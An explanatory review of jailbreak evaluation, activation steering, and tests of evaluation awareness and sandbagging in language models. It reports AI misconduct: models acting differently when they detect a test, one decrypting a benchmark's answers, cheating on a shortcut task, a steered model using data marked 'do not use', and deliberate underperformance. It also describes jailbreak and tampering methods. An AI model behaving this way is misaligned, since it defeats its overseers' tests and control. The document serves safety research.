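A function is surjective if it can produce every point in its target space. Here the function takes a prompt and returns the model's activations. A model accepts only a limited number of different prompts, while activations can vary continuously, so prompts can produce only separate points in that space. The proof shows that steering almost always moves the activations to a point that no prompt can produce.

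As an analogy, suppose that prompts could produce only whole numbers. If someone starts at 3 and adds an amount chosen at random from a continuous range, the chance of landing exactly on another whole number is zero.

The full proof has to deal with activations that depend on billions of weights in a complicated way. It builds on Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who proved that two different prompts almost never give the same activation at their last token. Their argument runs as follows:

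1. Choose two prompts, and let *h*(θ) be the squared distance between their activations when the model has weights θ. The prompts collide when *h*(θ) = 0.
2. For common types of language model, *h* is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, *x*² + *y*² − 1 is zero on a circle, and a circle's line has no area.
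3. Find one choice of weights for which the two prompts give different activations. This rules out the possibility that *h* is zero everywhere.
4. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. Gradient descent does not move them into it.

Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for accidental collisions in six models, using billions of comparisons, and found none.

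Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to a steered activation. Let *r* be the activation that the model computes for one prompt before adding a steering vector *v*, and let *r′* be the unsteered activation for some other prompt. They match when:

*g*(θ, *v*) = ‖*r′* − (*r* + *v*)‖² = 0

When *v* is zero, *g* reduces to the function *h* above, which is not zero everywhere. So *g* isn't zero everywhere either, and a randomly chosen steering vector has zero probability of producing a match.

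In practice, testers usually compute steering vectors by averaging the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random. This means *v* depends on the same weights as *r* and *r′*, so a systematic match is harder to rule out. To address this, Mishra and colleagues construct particular weights for which the match fails, under mild assumptions about how varied the testers' contrast prompts are. They also consider a steering vector designed to produce a match at one token. The activations then almost certainly differ at the next token.

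### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters). They steered each model away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten other questions.

The main test used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that works out a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries the tokens in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives a matching activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token, on any prompt or model.

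Mishra and colleagues then made the algorithm pick the closest token at each position anyway. In most cases this reproduced the original prompt exactly, and the model answered it as it normally would. The steered activations were therefore closer to those of the original request than to those of a hidden jailbreak of the same length.

SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so the other test used longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request, a known jailbreak method called many-shot prompting. In the Llama model, adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, whereas they should have moved closer if the examples worked in the same way as steering. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing even though its activations were further from the steered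 ones than with no examples.

Neither test comes close to searching all possible prompts, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. Their general conclusion rests on the proof.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

The theorem is about exact equality. Even a change to an activation too small to alter a single word of the reply would almost certainly produce an activation that no prompt can reach. So the unreachability of steered activations doesn't show that the steered model's behaviour is unusual, and prompts might get close enough to produce the same text. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, although their steered activations were well away from those of any token they tried.

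The theorem also treats activations as continuous, but computers store them with limited precision. Mishra and colleagues say that it does not cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Even ordinary 16-bit storage breaks the assumption. An activation made up of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take about 10^19,728 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^20,000 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share an activation. The probability that a prompt matches a steered activation is therefore no longer exactly zero, though a particular steered activation may still have no matching prompt.

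More importantly, many different activations can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is below zero and complies when it is above zero. The available prompts give scores of −2, −1 and 1.4, and steering moves the score from −1 to 1.3. No prompt gives 1.3, but the prompt that gives 1.4 gets the same answer.

This happened in the many-shot experiment, where the examples overcame refusals without reproducing the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues measured success by looking for refusal phrases, so some of these answers may not have been useful. In another check, they put a steered answer in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model repeated the text word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. The copy contained nothing that wasn't already in the prompt, but it shows that identical text can come from different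 activations.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that steering and prompting can even be interchangeable in their effect on answers. They describe a model's tendency to adopt a persona as a belief measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it adopts the persona divided by the probability that it doesn't. Steering changes the starting belief, and examples in the prompt add evidence:

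final log-odds = starting log-odds + effect of steering + evidence from examples

If the starting log-odds are −4, the probability is about 2%. Adding 6 to the log-odds raises the probability to about 88%, whether all 6 come from steering, all from examples, or 3 from each. Each further example adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas, including psychopathic and narcissistic ones. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, and varied the steering strength and the number of examples. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths they had not used to fit the formula.

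Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but object that steering and prompting remain different inside the model. Both findings can be true, since theirs concerns activations and Bigelow and colleagues' concerns the model's answers. Safety testers mostly care about the answers. However, Bigelow and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions about a persona, which are much simpler than detailed instructions for causing harm, and they could always supply examples of the behaviour they wanted. Their result therefore shows only that prompts can sometimes do what steering does.

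### Why tampering isn't proof

Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering does not imply that a prompt would work. They are right, and a simpler argument supports the conclusion without relying on matching activations. If a developer added a component to a model that replaced every reply with a refusal, no prompt could get a harmful answer, but anyone with the weights could delete the component and get one. That model would be useless as a product, but it shows that successful tampering doesn't guarantee a successful prompt.

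It is harder to say how often this happens in real models. Mishra and colleagues tested steering and a one-word prefill, which makes the model begin its answer with "Here", on 572 harmful requests. On six of the seven models, each attack succeeded at least 77% of the time. The seventh was a version of Llama 3 8B trained to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed. The prefill never worked on that model, but steering worked on 91% of requests.

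This is a clear example of a model that resists one simple attack but fails under steering. It does not show that the model would resist every prompt. Che and colleagues tested nine refusal models, including a Llama 3 8B model trained with the same method. They report that attackers could break all the safety-trained models, and that Cascade and fine-tuning were especially effective. The "Here" attack may have been too weak to expose an existing vulnerability to prompts.

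The theorem has little bearing on prediction or upper estimates, because both depend on how often attacks succeed, not on whether they produce the same activations. A tampering attack could work in a way no prompt can copy and still be a good indicator of which models are fragile. Even if steering and prompting did produce the same activations, testers would need data from many models to know how closely the success rates of the two methods agree.

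Mishra and colleagues recommend that testers report success rates for prompts and for internal access separately, instead of combining them into one measure of how easy a model is to jailbreak. For a closed model, reporting that prompts worked on 28% of questions and tampering on 66% would show a developer both what the known prompt attacks can do and how much suppressed knowledge is still in the weights. Reporting only the 66% would hide the difference, and an average of the two would not match the success rate of either kind of attacker.

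## Do prompt attacks and white-box attacks rank models differently?

Two attacks can rank models in the same order even if their success rates are very different. If tampering's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than prompting's on every model, the weakest model under one attack is also the weakest under the other, and anyone choosing between models needs only one of the tests. If the rankings differ, a prompt-only test could lead a buyer or a regulator to choose the wrong model.

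There is strong evidence that prompt attacks and white-box attacks have different success rates, but only weak evidence that they rank models differently. Few studies have tested the same models with both kinds of attack, and several of those cover only five or six models. Other differences between the tests could also explain much of the disagreement in their results.

### An audit with two steering methods

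Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, argue that safety audits need to go beyond prompts, and used steering to audit eight open models. They first presented the work at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They compared two ways of finding a steering direction:

- Universal Steering trains a predictor at each layer to tell two sets of labelled prompts apart. It finds the direction in which the predictor's output changes fastest, and adds it at every layer.
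- Representation Engineering takes the differences between the activations for paired prompts and finds the direction along which they vary most. It adds this direction only at the most influential layers.

The right strength varies between models, so the researchers searched for it in two stages. A judge sorted each answer into one of four groups: refusal, gibberish, redirection to something harmless, or compliance. In the first stage, the researchers looked for the strongest push at which the model still mostly refused and the weakest at which it mostly produced gibberish. In the second, they tested evenly spaced strengths between those two and kept the one that produced the most compliant answers.

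The search used 10 harmful requests and the final test used 100 others. Grok-4, a model from xAI, generated the requests, and the team filtered them by hand. Grok-4 also judged the answers. The table gives the share of test requests that got a compliant answer. Rank 1 is the most vulnerable model.

| Model | Universal Steering | Rank | Representation Engineering | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 1 | 76% | 3 |
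| Llama-3.3-70B (4-bit version) | 91% | 2 | 83% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 3 | 57% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 4 | 82% | 2 |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 5 | 0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 6 | 59% | 5 |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 7 | 67% | 4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 8 | 0% | 7.5 |

Agarwal and colleagues describe GPT-oss-120B as robust to both methods, but its 0% means the search found no working strength. The model mostly refused at lower strengths and mostly produced gibberish at higher ones. A better direction, other layers or a finer search might still work.

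Both GPT-oss models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) suggests this design may explain its unclear results when steering GPT-oss-20B. Agarwal and colleagues reached 94% on the same model, so one team's failure to steer a model is weak evidence that other teams would fail too.

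The 0% for Phi4-14B is different because the search did select a strength, but none of the 100 test answers complied. That strength may have been a poor choice, since ten requests give only a rough measure.

The answers that the judge counted as compliant were not always useful. One reply from Qwen3-0.6B listed steps for counterfeiting money but contained almost no usable information. It would probably have scored low on the StrongREJECT criteria.

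The study shows how closely two steering methods agree. It included no prompt attacks, so it cannot by itself show that steering and prompting rank models differently.

### How rank correlation works

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on an order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models:

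ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Phi4-3.8B ranks 7th under Universal Steering and 4th under Representation Engineering, so its *d* is 3 and it adds 9 to the sum. Phi4-14B and GPT-oss-120B tie for the last two places under Representation Engineering, so each gets a rank of 7.5. For all eight models, the squares add up to 34.5:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 34.5) / (8 × 63) = 0.59

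The eight models form 28 pairs. Universal Steering and Representation Engineering put 19 pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders, and one pair is tied. For example, Llama-3.1-8B looks far more vulnerable than Phi4-3.8B under Universal Steering (86% against 1%) but somewhat less vulnerable under Representation Engineering (57% against 67%).

Eight models are too few to measure the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Leaving out GPT-oss-120B, for which the search failed, lowers the correlation to 0.43.

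Even steering attacks therefore don't all measure the same "white-box robustness." Representation Engineering has a correlation of about 0.6 with Universal Steering, so a similar correlation for a prompt attack would be no reason to think that prompting and steering measure different things.

### Prompts found with and without access

Hong and colleagues tested the same five open models with 16 black-box attacks and four attacks that need white-box access, using the same 100 harmful requests and judge for both. All four white-box attacks change only the prompt. GCG, described earlier, uses gradients to search for a suffix, AutoDAN and COLD also search for prompts using signals from inside the model, and IFSJ adds examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The experiment therefore tests whether white-box access helps an attacker find prompts, but it does not test tampering.

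| Model | Plain requests | Black-box average | White-box average | Worst black-box attack | Worst white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |

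The black-box and white-box rankings appear unrelated. Their rank correlation is −0.10, both for the averages and for the worst cases. Judged by its worst attack, Qwen3-8B is the model most vulnerable to black-box attacks and least vulnerable to white-box attacks. But with only five models, the correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings were identical or exactly reversed.

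Some of the disagreement may also arise simply because models fail to understand some attacks. Ministral-8B looks safest under the black-box attacks, yet it gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests and to only 25% after the attacks had rewritten them. Several of these attacks hide the request in code or in pictures made of characters, and Hong and colleagues found cases in which a model answered the plain request but could not decipher the rewritten one. Ministral's low score may therefore reflect weak comprehension, and it might have ranked differently if fewer of the attacks had disguised the request.

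The correlation also depends on how attacks are scored. Hong and colleagues also report the share of requests for which an attack turned a safe answer into a harmful one, and on this measure the correlation between the two groups of attacks is 0.60. But a model that answers many harmful requests without an attack has fewer safe answers that can change, so it tends to score lower under both groups. When each score is divided by the model's initial share of safe answers, the correlation falls back to −0.20.

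The averages also depend on which attacks are in each group. Success rates on a single model had a standard deviation of 22 to 35 percentage points across attacks. There were only four white-box attacks, so replacing one could easily change the ranking.

### Weight editing and prompting on the same models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* includes a small comparison of tampering with prompt attacks. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models, tested the edited models on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and compared the results with success rates for prompt attacks on the same benchmark. They tested the edited models with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message.

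| Model | PAIR | Gradient-optimised suffix | Weight edit, system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.5% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.0% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.5% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 58.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 51.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 54.5% | Not reported | 78.0% | 79.2% |

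With the system prompt, the rank correlation between models' vulnerability to the weight edit and to PAIR is about 0.7, mainly because the Qwen models are much more vulnerable than the Llama models to both attacks. Without the system prompt, the correlation falls to about 0.1, and Llama 2 7B, which ties for most resistant to PAIR, becomes the most vulnerable to the weight edit.

The apparent difference in rankings may not come from the type of attack alone, because the system prompt changed too. The PAIR figures come from runs with the system prompt, and the weight-edit figures come from runs without it. Arditi and colleagues had a good reason to drop it for the weight edit, since an attacker who holds the weights can do the same. But that attacker could also run PAIR without the system prompt, and the table has no figures for that.

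The omission matters because system prompts can strongly affect prompt attacks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and gave seven open models system prompts describing different personalities. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. Personalities could also lower the rate, and a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Shifts of this size could change how the models rank even when the kind of attack stays the same.

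### Defences that reverse the order

Defended models are better examples, because a defence may work against one kind of attack but not another. For instance, circuit breaking trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Its developers reported that an embedding-space attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests against a protected Mistral model and 9.6% against a protected Llama 3 8B.

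*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved the attack's optimiser and starting point, which raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Schwinn and Geisler then judged 20 answers per request, taken at different stages of the attack, and reached 100% on both models. They also mention that other evaluators had found hand-written jailbreaks that worked, so the defence was not fully resistant to prompts either.

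Their attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breaking. The attack shows that the original test overstated the defence's robustness, but it cannot rank the five models because they all tie. Strong tampering often makes models hard to rank. For example, Hossain and colleagues found that most added defences did little to lower harmfulness after malicious tampering.

Prefills, which fall between prompting and tampering, can also shrink the differences between models. In one set of tests by Struppek and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 scored 47%, 39% and 35% without a prefill, and 94%, 94% and 92% with one. Before rounding, the order stayed the same, but the spread fell from 12 percentage points to 3. With a different judge, all three reached 100% with a prefill.

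*Deep Ignorance* reports a clearer reversal between circuit breaking and filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Circuit breaking could stop a model from using this information when the prompt supplied it, but filtering could not. Filtering held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking. A tester who used only prompts with supporting documents would therefore prefer circuit breaking, while one who used only fine-tuning on harmless text would prefer filtering.

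The ranking of defences in that study also differed between white-box attacks. Under latent-space attacks, a version of circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did better on text-completion questions. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied the information. This is good evidence that the ranking of defences can depend on the attack, but it concerns suppressed knowledge and may not apply to the refusals of ordinary chat models.

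### Evidence that the order is similar

The largest comparison on refusals, by Beyer and colleagues (described earlier), found much closer agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between an embedding-space attack and a set of prompt attacks.

They also report a Kendall's τ of 0.73 between the embedding-space attack and a set of prompt attacks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.73 corresponds to about 86% of pairs in the same order if there were no ties. In *Breaking Bad*, the two steering methods put 70% of the untied pairs in the same order. This white-box attack therefore agreed with the prompt attacks better than the two steering methods agreed with each other, although the two comparisons used different models.

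This result has two limitations. An embedding-space attack doesn't change the weights, so the result may not extend to weight editing or fine-tuning. The models also ranged from ones that almost any attack could break to ones with special defences, and most reasonable tests would rank those extremes the same way. A buyer is more likely to compare well-defended models with similar scores, where small errors can change the order.

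Che and colleagues tested nine refusal-trained and related models and found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well their five main prompt attacks worked, but that sample is too small to outweigh the larger sample.

Judges can also create a difference in order. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with gradient-optimised suffixes and with refusal-direction ablation, then gave the same answers to eight automated judges. Every judge found ablation far more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points. They did not agree on which model was weaker under the prompt attack:

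| Judge of the prompt attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The human labels show no clear difference between the models. The classifier missed many harmful answers about misinformation from Llama 3, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The labels come from one annotator, but they suggest that a study using either judge alone could have reported a false ranking. The gap between the two attacks was much too large for the choice of judge to reverse.

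### Comparing audits with black-box leaderboards

Public leaderboards cover many more models than any white-box audit, but they rarely measure the same thing. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models through prompts alone, with the providers' content filters on. Its jailbreak score averages three tests: manipulative instructions, requests in code or cipher, and PAIR. A steering audit of downloaded weights excludes those filters, so the leaderboard and the audit can rank models differently even if each model itself is equally robust to both kinds of attack.

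The overall ranking is even less suitable for comparison, because it also counts privacy, factual accuracy and unnecessary refusals. When Deniz and colleagues varied the weight given to each property, the broad tiers stayed stable but the order within them changed. The leaderboard's separate "adversarial robustness" score measures whether small changes in wording cause errors in ordinary language tasks, not whether a model resists jailbreaks.

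Among the models in *Breaking Bad*, the two GPT-oss models allow a limited comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of both with known jailbreaks in four categories of harm. The larger model did slightly better in every category, avoiding unsafe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% to 98.2% for the smaller one.

The larger model also did better under steering, where the smaller model complied with 94% and 76% of requests and the search failed on the larger one. The two models therefore rank in the same order under both kinds of attack, and only the size of the gap differs. That difference is hard to interpret because the two studies used different requests and judges. The matching order could also be chance, since two unrelated tests would agree on the order of two models half the time.

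The match is poorer for the other models. Hong and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but one shared model is not enough to tell whether two rankings agree. Agarwal and colleagues used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, so their results are not cleanly comparable with those for the full-precision model.

### What would settle the question

There is moderate evidence that prompt attacks and white-box attacks rank models differently when testing defences against recovering dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* found that the ranking of closely matched models reversed between the two kinds of attack. The evidence is weak for refusals in ordinary chat models. Beyer and colleagues found that one mild white-box attack ranked models in a similar order to prompt attacks, and no study has compared prompting with fine-tuning or weight editing on a large, varied set of models under matched conditions.

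A decisive experiment would need at least 30 models from many families, some of them close in robustness. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8, much narrower than with eight. The researchers would attack every model in three ways: with prompts found without access to its internals, with prompts found using its internals, and by tampering with the model itself. Comparing the two groups of prompts would isolate the effect of access, and comparing the prompt attacks with the tampering attacks would isolate the effect of changing the model.

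Several other details would matter:

- Every attack would use the same model versions, system prompts, test requests and judges, with separate requests for tuning.
- People would label a sample of answers from every group. Wan and colleagues labelled only the answers to the prompt attack, so they could not check whether the judges were equally accurate on both.
- The researchers would report results at several levels of effort, so that the strongest attacks do not leave every model near 100%.
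- They would measure each model's answers to plain requests and its general ability, both before and after tampering, to tell robustness from incomprehension or damage.

They would also need to know how well attacks of the same kind agree. A noisy test cannot agree closely with any other test, however similar the things they measure. If the noise in the two tests is independent, there is an approximate limit:

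highest expected correlation ≈ √(agreement between sets of prompt attacks × agreement between sets of tampering attacks)

If two sets of prompt attacks correlate at 0.9 and two sets of tampering attacks correlate at 0.6, about the same as the steering methods in *Breaking Bad*, then the highest correlation to expect between prompting and tampering is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.7 would therefore not suggest that they rank models differently, while a correlation of 0.2 across 30 models would be strong evidence that they do.

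## What do white-box tests add when the developer keeps the weights?

A developer releasing a single closed model needs to know how that model will behave in use, and knowing how it ranks against other models helps little. Users won't have access to its activations or weights, so the case for white-box tests depends on whether they reveal something about the model that prompts would miss.

### Models that recognise a test

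A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Sometimes the model mentions it in its answer or written reasoning, and sometimes only the activations show it.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, and they correctly classified current safety tests as tests. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model acts on it.

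Models have sometimes clearly acted on their awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the company's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Such behaviour would be more worrying in safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

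Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by making it more realistic, for example by replaying the openings of real conversations. With access to the activations, they can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, then repeat the same test.

### Steering against test awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment of this kind in detail. It used honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. In one, the model works for a company and finds that it could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. The experiment went as follows:

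1. The researchers ran the model on 100 honeypots. They recorded how often it took a misaligned action, such as deleting the files, and how often it said that it might be in a test.
2. They chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent evaluation awareness.
3. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, and ran the honeypots again.
4. They discarded garbled answers and compared the rates.

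Four of the directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, each ideally representing one concept. The researchers had labelled these with phrases such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

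Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. For some directions it also misbehaved, at rates of up to 8% to 9%. Most of the other directions gave misbehavior rates of zero or between 1% and 5%.

Strong steering can damage a model, so some misbehaviour might have nothing to do with tests. To check this, the researchers steered along ten random directions from the autoencoder. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. A fair estimate of the effect is therefore:

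effect of awareness ≈ misbehaviour with awareness suppressed − misbehaviour with random steering

For the most effective direction, this gives 8 or 9 percentage points, which is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 14 results. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 clean results would put the failure rate below about 3%, but the steering result is a good reason not to rely on that figure for honeypots the model doesn't recognise.

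Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios, with weaker results.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, most effective steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

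The research sabotage set had 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few answers. The steered newer model still misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 on both sets where the card gives a figure for the older model. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for only part of the newer model's good behaviour. An earlier snapshot from the same training run was more sensitive to the steering, and on the honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. The later training therefore seems to have made some real improvement.

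The team also steered the model during 50 longer conversations run by an automated auditor. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content", or the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than random steering did. In one conversation, the steered model trained on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the policy. The unsteered model had refused to use the data.

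### How far to trust the steering result

The random directions are a weaker control than they seem. The researchers scaled them to the same length as the other autoencoder directions but did not standardise the lengths of the four directions from contrasting prompts, so a large effect from one of those four could be partly due to its length. According to gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute later replicated the version of this test that Anthropic had used on Claude Opus 4.6 and added many control vectors.

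The steering may also have made the model less alert to fake or suspicious content in general, which could make it easier to talk into harmful behaviour whether or not it suspects a test. This fits the conversations with the auditor, where the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic also considers whether some directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the autoencoder labels refer to good or bad conduct.

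Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it judged that it was being tested. Steering made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned to associate with tests. The researchers computed the steering direction from the model before this training, so they did not need to know what it had been taught. However, adding type hints is a simple, harmless habit, and a model might suppress misconduct in a more complicated way.

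A steering test is better evidence about whether a clean score depends on the model recognising that it is being tested than about how often the model will misbehave in use. Even a successful test does not predict that frequency, because the honeypots are deliberately tempting and steering puts the model into an internal state that prompts almost never reproduce exactly.

### Newer models

Awareness of being tested has become more common since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers increasingly look for it in the activations. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and studied the effect of suppressing it. Later in 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour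 had so far been modest.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no information about how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

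This is a good objection, because a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody real will be hurt. The 43% figure doesn't distinguish these cases, but repeating the audits with the model's awareness of the test suppressed could show which way the effect goes.

OpenAI's models raise the same problem. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only cases where awareness affected a choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and says readers should consider its results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

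Prompts alone can provide some of this evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

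This experiment needs no access to the model's internals, and any developer could run it. But it is easier to convince a model that it is being tested than that it isn't, since a prompt that insists the situation is real may look suspicious. Prompts can therefore show that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, while steering can help testers get closer to a state in which the model no longer suspects a test.

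### Abilities a model hides

Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of what a model can do, because the model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. If a model sandbagged on questions about biological weapons, its developer might release it with weaker safeguards than it needed.

Open refusals are easier to deal with. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some of GPT-6 Astra's capability tests, which gives a cautious upper bound. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also combined the scores from all the snapshots it tested, so a weak score from one snapshot would not hide a stronger score from another. These methods don't help if every snapshot gives plausible wrong answers instead of refusing.

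Researchers study this case by training models to hide abilities on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the full ability is known, testers can measure how much of it an attack brings back:

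share recovered = (score after the attack − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, an attack that reaches 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality worked examples was often enough to recover the full ability. The same fine-tuning could also unlock other hidden abilities, even those behind different passwords. When they had no worked examples but could grade answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts, often worked too. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. This could be a serious limit if the model is better than any human expert at the task, since nobody could write the examples.

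Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward good answers the model produces. If a model shows its hidden skill only once in a million tries, a training run with 1,000 tries will almost certainly produce nothing to reward. If a model avoided good answers to prevent this training, researchers would call it exploration hacking.

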